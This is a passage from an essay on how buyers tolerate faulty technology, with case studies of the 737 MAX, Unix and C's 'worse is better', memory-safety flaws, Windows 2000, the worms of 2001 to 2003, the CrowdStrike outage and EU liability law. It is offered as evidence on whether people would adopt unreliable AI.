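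It is unclear how much the 1926 law improved safety. Airlines had a fatal accident for every 1.4 million miles in 1927 and for every 0.9 million in 1928, after the licensing rules had taken effect. The record improved sharply only in 1930, as lights and radio beacons spread and airlines gained experience. But the federal government began certifying planes when airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers a year, forty years before it set safety standards for cars.

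### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification worked well enough that later passengers rarely thought about which model of plane they were boarding. In 2018 and 2019, because they trusted certification, some boarded a model with a fatal fault. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which assisted Indonesia's inquiry (*Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Together, the crashes killed 346 people, almost as many as died in accidents on domestic American airlines in all of the 1930s.

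The main fault was in flight-control software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, the software automatically pushed it down to prevent a stall. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor (Samoa Observer, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). On the Lion Air flight, that sensor gave false readings, and the software kept forcing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Euronews (2019) reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

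The investigators also blamed training and maintenance. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), their report treats Boeing as the catalyst for a crash that also required other failures. The sensor was faulty, but MCAS worked as programmed. No number of test flights with a working sensor would have revealed the danger.

The MAX stayed in service after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the system that MCAS used to move the nose, and Boeing started work on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Airlines kept accepting new planes, and passengers kept boarding them, for the four months until the second crash.

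Airlines and regulators then grounded the MAX within days. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own planes, and China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to do the same on March 11. European regulators followed on March 12, and the FAA on March 13. About 387 were in service by then. The American grounding lasted twenty months, until November 2020. Before the planes returned, Boeing made the changes to MCAS that it had announced after the Indonesian report. The system would now act only if two sensors agreed, push the nose down only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than a pilot could overcome.

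Customers therefore did little to keep a certified plane with a fatal fault out of service. Passengers could not have known the crash rate before the first accident, and afterward they had official assurances that the plane was safe. Airlines knew more, but they had already paid for their planes, and switching to Airbus meant waiting years. The FAA itself had incomplete information. In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines.

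Boeing's direct loss, which Carlsmith puts at about $20 billion, gives any plane maker a strong reason to be careful, as defenders of the claim about unreliable AI can fairly reply. But Boeing already knew that crashes were expensive, and that did not prevent the fault.

Airlines were willing to buy the MAX again once they expected it to be safe. In June 2019, while the plane was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAXs. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, a few weeks after the FAA cleared the plane to fly. Boeing's deliveries of all 737 models fell from 580 in 2018 to 43 in 2020, then recovered to 396 in 2023. They dropped to 265 in 2024, when the FAA limited production after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and a strike closed Boeing's factories for weeks. In 2025 Boeing delivered 447.

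## Unix, C and the "worse is better" thesis

Most software faults do far less harm than the one in the 737 MAX, so software makers have more freedom to release something imperfect. The best-known argument for doing so is "worse is better", the thesis that simple, incomplete software spreads faster than software designed to be right. Richard Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better* applied it to Unix, an operating system from Bell Labs, and to C, the programming language Unix was written in. Gabriel ran a company that sold Lisp, a rival language popular in AI research. In 1989 a colleague asked him why people preferred C and Unix to Lisp, and he joked that worse is better. He developed the joke into a talk, which was poorly received at a Lisp conference in 1990 but spread widely by email, and a magazine printed it in 1991.

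### The two styles of design

Gabriel contrasts the "MIT approach", which produced the main versions of Lisp, with the "New Jersey approach", which produced early Unix and C. Designers in both camps want the same four qualities but rank them differently. The ranking depends partly on the difference between a program's interface, which its users deal with, and its implementation, the code behind it.

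| Quality | MIT approach ("the right thing") | New Jersey approach ("worse is better") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | Important, especially in the interface | The most important quality, especially in the implementation |
| Correctness | Designers allow no errors | Slightly less important than simplicity |
| Consistency | As important as correctness, and worth a little simplicity and completeness | Designers can give some of it up for simplicity, but would rather drop rare cases |
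| Completeness | The design covers all reasonably expected cases, even if that makes it less simple | The first quality to go whenever it would complicate the implementation |

He admits that he caricatured the New Jersey approach to make it look obviously bad. He then argues that it works better anyway.

### The interrupted system call

Gabriel's main example is a conversation between a programmer from MIT and one from Berkeley who worked on Unix. A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something for it, such as read a file. The program treats the call as a single instruction, but the operating system may take a long time to carry it out. If an interrupt arrives partway through, perhaps because the user has pressed a key to pause the program, the computer has to save the program's state so that it can resume later. Usually it only needs to save a few details,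 including the program counter, which records the instruction the program has reached. During a system call that isn't enough, because the counter doesn't show how much of the call the operating system has completed.

The MIT programmer thought the operating system should handle an interrupted call itself. It should back out of the call and reset the program counter to the instruction that made it, so that the program makes the call again after the interrupt. In Unix, the call always finishes but sometimes returns an error code, meaning it failed, and the programmer has to write a test for that code and retry the call. The Berkeley programmer considered this test easy to write. The MIT programmer objected that Unix's implementation was simple only because its interface was complicated.

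The MIT solution took about a hundred pages of code, according to a rebuttal that Gabriel later wrote under a pseudonym, and a small mistake almost anywhere in it could cause serious errors. The Unix solution took hardly any code, but every programmer had to remember the test. Some forgot, and their programs crashed when a user interrupted and resumed them. In terms of the adoption rule, Unix saved its makers work by raising m, the cost of checking, for everyone else. But Unix did report the failure, so a careful programmer could make the failure harmless.

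### How worse software spreads

Gabriel argues that Unix and C succeeded partly because they were simple, so programmers could easily adapt them to new types of computer. They also needed little memory or speed, so they ran well even on the half of computers that were worse than the median. He says they offered about 50% to 80% of what people wanted from an operating system and a language, which many people found satisfactory. Users then got used to having less, and there was pressure to improve the software until it did perhaps 90% of what they wanted.

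Meanwhile, designers of the right thing were still working on the last 20% of the features, which took 80% of the effort. The finished product ran well only on the most sophisticated machines, and by then most of the people who could improve software were working on the worse-is-better kind. Lisp compilers, the programs that turn Lisp code into machine instructions, were about as good as C compilers by 1987, but far more experts wanted to work on C. *Lisp* (1991), Gabriel's longer paper from which the essay comes, supports the comparison on speed. In three benchmarks from 1987, Lisp programs took 0.90 to 1.07 times as long as C programs. However, they were 21% to 48% larger, which was a real drawback on a small computer.

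The thesis depends on the first version being "basically good", in Gabriel's words, and portable, a condition that people who repeat the slogan often leave out. He warned readers not to conclude from the success of C that it was the right language for AI software, because there the 50% solution was not basically right. His warning was about which language to write AI in, not whether people would use AI that half works, but it shows that he did not expect every half-finished product to succeed. The condition is less useful because he did not say how to tell in advance whether a product meets it, so it is tempting to judge whether a product was basically good by whether it spread.

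### The case against the thesis

Gabriel himself wrote one of the best rebuttals. In the winter of 1991–92 he attacked his own essay in *Worse is Better is Worse*, under the name of Nickieben Bourbaki, supposedly a childhood friend. Bourbaki denies that anybody deliberately designs software the New Jersey way, arguing that all designers compromise, usually because of outside limits such as machine size. He also doubts that the MIT solution to the interrupted call was better, since such long, delicate code was likely to contain bugs of its own.

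Bourbaki's most damaging objection is that Unix never beat a better rival on the same machine. Its developers wrote it for the PDP-11, a small computer that a laboratory could afford on a modest research grant. The main alternative on that machine was RT-11, which Bourbaki calls "vastly worse than Unix". The operating systems that Gabriel admired ran on the PDP-10, a much more expensive computer with a memory limit that its makers never really fixed. When people replaced their PDP-11s, they often bought a Vax, which cost about a fifth as much as a PDP-10 and also ran Unix. Unix was therefore more a parasite on cheap, popular hardware than a virus. Bourbaki's point about the PDP-11 is strong, but he goes too far in saying that Unix had no rival on the Vax, because the computer's maker sold its own operating system, VMS.

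If he is right, the spread of Unix is weaker evidence of tolerance for unreliability than the spread of gasoline cars is. Someone who bought a gasoline car in 1905 could have bought a more dependable electric one, but a laboratory with a PDP-11 had nothing better to run on it, so u, the value of the next best option, was low. Choosing an imperfect product over a worse one does not show that people care little about quality.

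Gabriel replied under his own name in the autumn of 1992 with *Is Worse Really Better?*, which argues in evolutionary terms that a system has an advantage over its rivals if it occupies a large territory and shapes its surroundings before they arrive. He does not mention the PDP-11, but this partly meets the objection. If simple software wins by arriving early, a fair contest may never take place, and the lack of one does not count against the thesis. However, this reply makes the thesis harder to test. Gabriel also suggests that admirers of the right thing may have measured quality wrongly, and that their systems may not have been better. He lists cars, stereos and televisions among other products that fit the pattern. He expected C++, an extension of C, to become the leading language of its kind, but called that prospect "chilling".

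For a conference in 2000, Gabriel again argued both sides, writing one paper against worse is better and, about a month later, another in favor of it. The second, *Back to the Future* (Gabriel, 2000), defends languages like C because they give programmers control over small details. It even argues that their difficulty has some merit, since it makes people work slowly. Gabriel later admitted that he still could not decide between the two positions.

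In "Worse is worse", a December 2003 post quoted in C2 Wiki's *Worse Is Better*, Sun Microsystems engineer Jim Waldo argued that C was better than Lisp by the standards of the people who chose it. C produced faster code, was easier to learn, was easier for groups to use and ran well on cheaper computers. He made the same argument about video recorders. VHS had a poorer picture than Betamax, but its tapes held longer programs and its machines cost less. Waldo was angry that engineers used the slogan "worse is better" to excuse shoddy work and to persuade themselves that customers would not pay for anything better.

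Waldo is probably right that "worse is better" was never much of a paradox. Small firms that bought gasoline trucks weren't choosing the worse truck by their own standards either. But his account assumes that people knew what they were giving up. People who chose C could see its speed and price right away, while one of its main drawbacks became expensive only later.

### Incomplete software and defective software

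"Worse is better" is mostly about missing features, though people often quote it to explain why buyers put up with bugs. Its figure of 50% to 80% is the share of what users want that the software provides, not a success rate. An operating system that worked only half the time would have been useless.

An incomplete program can be worth more than an unreliable one. Suppose a user has 100 jobs to do, each worth $2 (the figures are invented). One program can do only 50 but always gets them right, so it is worth $100, and the user does the rest by hand. Another attempts all 100 and ruins half of them without warning. If each ruined job costs $2, the second program is worth nothing, and if each costs $10, it loses its user $400. Both programs are "50% solutions", but the first program's user can find out what is missing before buying it and plan around that. The second program's user has to check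 everything or discover the failures afterward.

The essay doesn't entirely separate incomplete software from defective software. It allows designers to give up a little correctness for simplicity, and counts it as a benefit that programmers learn to sacrifice "some safety" for performance. But it doesn't support the idea that seriously defective software will spread. Anyone who applies it to AI should first ask whether "worse" means incomplete, as with a chatbot that can't book flights, or defective, as with one that books the wrong flight.

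### Memory-safety flaws as a delayed cost

C also has an important defect, or at least makes defects very easy to write. A C program can read and write the computer's memory directly, and nothing in the language checks that it stays within the part it is supposed to use. If a programmer reserves space for a 20-letter name and forgets to check the length, a 500-letter name will overwrite whatever comes after that space in memory. This error is called a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully can change a value that controls what he is allowed to do, or make the computer run his own code. In another common type of error, called use-after-free, a program keeps using memory that it has already given up and that may now hold something else.

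*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that languages such as Java and Python prevent these errors with runtime checks and automatic memory management, while C and C++ omit the checks for speed and control. A buffer overflow, unlike Unix's interrupted call, need not return an error code, so the programmer may never learn of it.

Experts knew about the danger early. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) traces this knowledge to a 1972 security analysis for the U.S. Air Force, which described similar attacks and noted that countermeasures would slow computers down. The first large incident of this kind came in 1988, three years before Gabriel's essay appeared in print, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, exploited a buffer overflow. From 1997 onward, programmers proposed or added defenses, such as marking areas of memory from which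 the computer may not run code, but these did not make C safe.

The adoption rule treats L, the loss from a failure, as fixed, but in this case it grew. A buffer overflow on a laboratory's PDP-11 was mostly a nuisance to the people who worked there. Once networked computers held money and private messages, the same mistake could let a stranger break in from anywhere, and by then much of the world's important software was written in C or C++. A buyer could have correctly calculated in 1975 that C was worth using, but the same figures would have been badly wrong by 2000.

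Microsoft reported in 2019 that these flaws accounted for about 70% of the catalogued vulnerabilities in its products over the previous decade, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection*. The same paper cites a 2024 estimate by Google that they made up 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. Google's figure is more worrying because it covers flaws that attackers used.

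*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) explains why people did not switch languages: the amount of existing code is enormous, much of it has to run fast, some of it has safety certificates that a rewrite would invalidate, and other software depends on it. Instead, engineers spent decades adding defenses, none of which eliminated the problem. This fits Gabriel's mechanism, in which a system that has become dominant attracts all the effort at improvement. But the software did not end up almost right in this respect, as he had expected it to.

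### The move to memory-safe languages

The best evidence that memory-safety flaws were avoidable comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google began writing new parts of it in memory-safe languages, including Rust, and left most of the old code alone. Rust does most of its checking before a program runs, so it is about as fast as C. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

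The number of memory-safety flaws is a better guide than their share, which can fall merely because people find more flaws of other kinds. The number fell by more than three quarters, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). If the counts and the shares cover the same flaws, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to perhaps 150 over the same period.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. If another nine remain undiscovered, the rate is 2 per million, still 500 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison probably favors Rust somewhat, since people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Kobzol (2026) also warns in *How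 memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that programmers treat potential vulnerabilities differently in Rust than in C and C++, which makes the counts hard to compare. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large.

Google's programmers also seem to work faster in Rust than in C++. Their Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review, and the team undoes medium and large ones about a quarter as often. If other companies find the same, new software may no longer require the trade-off between safety and speed of development that programmers have made for about fifty years.

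Rust is not perfectly safe. Programmers can switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes memory-safety bugs that Microsoft researchers found in Rust's own standard libraries, some of which could affect even programs that never used an unsafe section. Rust also has not replaced the older languages. Microsoft now gives it the same internal support as C++, and more than 100 of the company's projects build their Rust code with a new tool made for Windows, but a Microsoft engineer writes in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that C++ "still dominates".

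The old code is the harder problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for tools that translate C into Rust automatically. Okhravi and colleagues, who designed the tests for these tools, expect that people will still have to supervise the translation. In at least one case, a team's translation included a safe version of a function, but the program used only the unsafe version. Another option is to leave the code in C and compile it differently. Sarnacki (2026), in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, describes Fil-C, a tool that tracks which memory each part of a program may use and stops the program if it tries to use any other memory. The bug remains, but it causes a crash, which is usually recoverable, instead of a break-in.

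In November 2026 Google fixed a buffer overflow in a C++ file from 2017 that Android uses to make thumbnails of pictures and videos. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk*, an attacker might have been able to take over a phone without its owner touching anything, though no such attack had been confirmed. About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix, and some of those may also have the flaw. Their owners didn't choose C++, and few could have known about its use when they bought their phones.

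## Commercial software sold with known bugs and patched later

Google could fix the Android flaw of November 2026 on phones already in use by sending out a patch, an update that repairs installed software. Patches let companies sell software they know is faulty and fix it later, and companies have sold much commercial software this way for decades. Early cars and planes had many faults that nobody yet knew how to fix, whereas software makers often could fix a fault before the sale but choose not to wait.

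### Why selling first and fixing later can pay

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company deciding when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterward. If the company releases early, customers get the program sooner but with more bugs. The key assumption is that a patch costs almost the same however many copies it repairs, since sending out one more copy costs almost nothing. The benefit of an early release grows with the number of customers, so the larger the market, the more a company gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later.

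The following example is much simpler than the paper's model, and its figures are invented. A company has a program with one serious bug. It can sell the program now, or spend six months finding and removing the bug first. Having the program six months sooner is worth $20 to each customer. The bug would cost each customer $30 over the program's life, but only $5 if the company sends out a patch soon after release. Writing the patch costs the company $1 million more than removing the bug before release. Customers know all this and will pay accordingly.

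If the company releases early and patches, each customer is $15 better off than if they had waited, and the company can add that $15 to the price. With N customers it gains 15N − 1,000,000 dollars, so early release pays if there are more than about 67,000 customers. If the product were a heater with the same benefits and losses, but each repair required a $20 home visit from a mechanic, the company would lose $5 per customer by releasing early, however many customers it had.

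| Customers | Gain from releasing the software early and patching it | Gain from releasing the heater early and repairing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | −$850,000 | −$50,000 |
| 50,000 | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | −$500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $14,000,000 | −$5,000,000 |

If each visit cost $10 instead, the heater company would gain from early release in every row. At either cost, the number of customers does not affect the company's decision, which matches the paper's finding that market size plays no role in the quality of physical goods. Arora and colleagues find that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterward.

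They also find, less expectedly, that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A monopolist keeps its price high, so it sells to fewer people than would benefit, and a smaller market gives it less reason to release early. Suppose 100,000 people would benefit from the program in the example, but only 50,000 will pay the monopolist's price. The monopolist would lose $250,000 by releasing early, so it waits. If all 100,000 had the program, early release would produce a net gain of $500,000.

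The working-paper version of the model (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) adds a second company. The company whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get more value from it because they can use it sooner and the company invests more in patching. There is some evidence that competition also affects patching in practice. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that the time companies took to patch their flaws depended both on direct rivals and on companies in other markets that shared the same flaw.

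If the model is right, the market can reward a company for releasing a faulty product sooner, and its customers can benefit too. However, this depends on customers knowing about the bug. If they didn't know about the one in the example, the company could release early, skip the patch and still charge the extra $20. With a million customers, it would collect an extra $20 million, and the customers would lose $30 million to the bug. The conclusion also assumes that customers install the patch, and that the bug does no damage before then that the patch can't repair.

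### The known defects in Windows 2000

In February 2000, a few days before Microsoft launched Windows 2000, an operating system mainly for businesses, a journalist obtained an internal memo about the software's faults. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Rushing to Clean Up the Code* (2000), the memo warned that customers did not want to buy "products with over 63,000 potential known defects". Headlines repeated the number, usually without the word "potential".

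The memo included several different counts. *63 000 bugs in Windows 2000* (Maunder, 2000) lists 21,000 problems that Microsoft had postponed, some of them real bugs and others extra features, and 27,000 comments in which programmers had marked unfinished or forgotten work. It also lists 65,000 "potential issues", of which about 28,000 were likely to be real problems, and this seems to be the memo's best estimate of real defects. The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) gives slightly different figures and calls the headline number of 63,000 "severely misleading", since much of the code worked but was less elegant than Microsoft wanted. The categories don't add up to 63,000 in either account.

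The true number may still have been much higher. Kilgallen, who discussed the memo on the online forum Usenet, knew people who expected about five defects per thousand lines of revised code and ten per thousand lines of new code. At the lower rate, the 40 million lines that he attributed to Windows 2000 would contain 200,000 defects. He thought this estimate supported press reports that the memo's figure came from a single code-scanning program, which would have missed many bugs and raised some false alarms.

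Microsoft had declared the code finished in December 1999, so it launched Windows 2000 on February 17 with the defects still in it. Buyers knew roughly what to expect. Many analysts advised companies to wait for the first or second "service pack", a large bundle of patches, before switching over completely, and one at the research firm Gartner predicted that a quarter of companies would have trouble switching. Hundreds of companies had still approved the system by the launch, according to Maunder. Years of crashes had probably lowered people's expectations, much as Gabriel thought Unix had taught its users to accept less. Microsoft kept patching Windows 2000 until July 2010.

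Companies that waited for the service pack were applying the adoption rule sensibly. They expected the success rate to rise within months, and let more eager customers find the bugs for them. But they had only a general idea of what was wrong. According to eWeek, the software expert Boris Beizer thought that people should tolerate bugs, but that sellers should give them the facts and trust them to make "the right risk decisions". Microsoft had a list of potential defects in Windows 2000, and customers learned of it through a leak.

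A customer who lost work because of one of these bugs could expect little compensation, because software licenses generally disclaim most of the seller's liability. The license for Windows 10, for example, limits claims to direct damages, up to the amount the customer paid for the software. Under such a license, the buyer bears nearly all of L in the adoption rule.

### Error reports and monthly patches

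Microsoft also became much better at finding out which bugs caused the most errors. From 2001, Windows XP offered to send Microsoft a report when a program crashed. In October 2002 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told customers that about 20% of the bugs caused 80% of the errors, and that 1% caused half of the errors. If the 28,000 likely defects in Windows 2000 followed the same pattern, fixing the right 280 would have prevented half of the errors.

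Internal testing could not have produced such a precise ranking, because Microsoft could not reproduce every combination of hardware and programs its customers used. Error reports therefore strengthened the case for releasing software early. They also turned customers into unpaid testers, though people who sent reports got better software in return.

In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Companies' technicians had to test each patch in case it broke something else, and they had complained that they couldn't keep up when patches arrived at unpredictable times. A fixed date can delay a patch by several weeks. Once a patch is released, attackers can also compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

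### The worms of 2001 to 2003

Customers' tolerance of Microsoft's bugs neared its limit when worms began to exploit them on a large scale. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software and infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. In September a second worm, Nimda, attacked the same software, and Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to start looking for other web server software immediately.

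Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, responded on January 15, 2002 with a memo telling all staff to choose fixing security problems over adding features whenever the two conflicted. Microsoft then stoped work on new Windows features for about two months while some 8,500 employees reviewed the code for flaws. The pause is good evidence that buyers can force a dominant company to make its product more reliable. It also shows how much they had already tolerated, since Microsoft had built a near-monopoly while giving features priority.

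The memo could do little about the code Microsoft had already sold. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it, and neither had Microsoft on some of its own machines. The Blaster worm, which appeared that August, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier.

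These worms exposed a problem with selling software first and fixing it later. A patch may cost its maker almost nothing to copy, but every customer has to spend time testing and installing it. Customers also have too little reason to do so, because part of the harm from an unpatched computer falls on others. August, Dao and Kim point out that attackers use such computers to send spam and flood other people's systems with traffic. They also cite the WannaCry attack, which cost billions of dollars even though the patch for it had come out two months earlier. In another attack, NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk lost $200 million to $300 million when it had to halt operations at 76 port terminals.

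A company can avoid much of this delay by running the software on its own servers, where it can install a patch for all its customers at once. According to *Patching the Cloud*, an economic model of software sold this way, the company then also bears a larger share of the costs of its defects. A company can also install updates on its customers' machines automatically. Security companies mostly do this, because their products have to recognize new attacks within hours.

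### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The update contained new instructions for detecting attacks, one of which needed 21 inputs. CrowdStrike later explained that Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read the last one from memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. C and C++ allow this kind of memory error.

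CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could receive the correction. In most cases a technician had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that about 97% of the affected machines were working again by July 24, and that Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers manually. During the recovery, repair costs rose with every customer, as they do for the heater company, but CrowdStrike's customers did most of the repair work.

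CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at about the same time. If it had started with 1% of the machines, only about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped the release. It later promised to release such updates in stages.

ITPro puts the affected companies' losses at $5.4 billion. That estimate, from the insurer Parametrix, covers only the largest American companies (the Fortune 500) and excludes Microsoft, so the worldwide total was probably higher. Delta was the worst-hit American airline. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, disrupting travel for more than a million customers and losing over $500 million by its own estimate. United cancelled about 1,500 flights.

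### What the outage cost CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike kept most of its business after a conspicuous failure, whereas Russell predicted that a robot cooking the cat would drive customers away. CrowdStrike said that in the quarter after the outage it kept more than 97% of the recurring revenue that was up for renewal. By July 2025, its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) was $4.66 billion, 20% more than a year earlier (CrowdStrike, 2025). By the end of October 2026, it was $6.26 billion, 27% more than a year earlier (secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal*, 2026). The company's revenue for that quarter was $1.58 billion. Its profit was $24.9 million, compared with a loss of $26.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*).

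These figures understate the cost of the outage. CrowdStrike's recurring revenue had grown by 37% in the year to July 2023 and 32% the following year, so 20% was a sharp slowdown. If growth had slowed only as much as it did the year before, to 27%, recurring revenue in July 2025 would have been roughly $250 million higher. Part of the shortfall probably came from the extra products and time that CrowdStrike gave customers to compensate for the outage. Retention is also a lenient test, because many customers had multi-year contracts and replacing security software on thousands of computers is a big job.

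CrowdStrike's share price fell by 11% on the day of the outage and was down by more than a third two weeks later, but it recovered within about six months. The company split each share into four in July 2026, so its total market value is a better measure of later changes. That value was a little over $80 billion just before the outage and about $235 billion in November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Much of the rise may have little to do with investors forgiving the outage. CrowdStrike gave the "AI technology wave" as one reason for its growth, and its shares might have risen even more without the outage.

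CrowdStrike's customers had reason to stay. They were weighing a few terrible days against years of protection from break-ins, and any rival's program would also have to run deep inside their computers. The outage was mostly recoverable, since the machines worked again once technicians had deleted the file. The case is strong evidence that buyers will forgive a rare failure, even a huge one, if they can recover from it and need the product, but weak evidence that they would tolerate frequent failures. If CrowdStrike had caused a second outage that autumn, it would probably have lost many more customers.

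### Who paid for the outage

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its March 2026 annual report, records outage expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the first fiscal year and $117.7 million in the second. Together these are about 3% of the $5.4 billion that large American companies are estimated to have lost. The total excludes the extra products and lost sales, and CrowdStrike expected more legal costs. Even so, its customers, their insurers and people who had never bought Falcon bore most of the loss.

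United Airlines recovered some of its CrowdStrike losses from its own insurers. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid and that United is suing an eighth for its $5 million share. Shareholders sued CrowdStrike, alleging that it had misled them about how well it tested its software. A judge dismissed that suit in January 2026, and the shareholders did not appeal.

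The stranded passengers were harmed as bystanders, since most had probably never heard of Falcon. Some of them also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike's announcement at the time, the judge held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from making their own rules about airline services, also blocked claims against an airline's software supplier. In September 2026 one passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

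Delta's lawsuit is the main test of whether a large customer can make a software company pay. The airline sued in a Georgia court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta at the same time. Delta argues that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or a staged rollout (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). It also says it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike forced this one through (ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*). CrowdStrike replies that Delta's outdated systems slowed its recovery. The figures for United partly support this, although Delta may have depended more on Falcon.

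On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike but allowed its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to continue. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. The gross negligence claim matters most, because under Georgia law a contract's limit on liability generally does not cover gross negligence. The cybersecurity expert Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, so a customer may win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company to owe Delta at most a few million dollars, according to Gizmodo.

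Delta and CrowdStrike were still gathering evidence in March 2026, and the case was undecided in June, almost two years after the outage. If Delta wins close to $500 million, software companies will have a much stronger reason to test their updates. An award of only a few million would leave CrowdStrike paying for a small fraction of the harm the outage caused.

### European law on defective software

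The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. The 1985 law it replaces did not clearly do so. If a defective program injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data, the maker has to compensate them even if the maker was not careless. A license can't exclude this liability. The maker is also responsible for defects it introduces in later updates, and for failing to supply the security updates needed to keep a product safe. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date.

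The directive would have changed little about the CrowdStrike outage. Only individuals can claim under it, so Delta could not. It does not cover property that people use only for work, and it does not compensate a passenger who merely missed a flight or paid for a hotel. A patient harmed because a hospital's computers failed might have a claim. The directive mainly raises the cost of faults that physically hurt people or destroy their belongings, and it leaves most business losses to contracts and insurance.

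It is hard to decide how much liability software makers should bear. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, an economic study of security flaws, finds that the best share of liability for patching depends on how likely attacks are before a patch exists and how much damage they could do. Very strict liability could also do harm by delaying useful products, since Arora and colleagues find in their model that some early releases with bugs leave people better off.

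The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, regulates security flaws before they cause harm. It will ban the sale in the EU of software and connected devices with known flaws that attackers could exploit. Companies will also have to provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, companies have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The other main duties apply from December 11, 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

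Under these rules, Microsoft could still have launched Windows 2000 with thousands of known bugs, as long as none of them was an exploitable security flaw. Companies in Europe will still be able to sell software first and fix it later, but they will no longer be allowed to leave security flaws unfixed.

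## The Pentium division error and the Xbox 360 failures

A company can't send out a patch for a fault in its product's circuits. Like the heater company in the earlier example, it has to pay for each repair or make the customer pay. Intel and Microsoft both faced this problem after selling millions of defective products. Intel's Pentium chip got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, and the outcry forced Intel to offer every owner a replacement. About a quarter of Microsoft's Xbox 360 consoles broke within two years, by one estimate, but the console remained popular.

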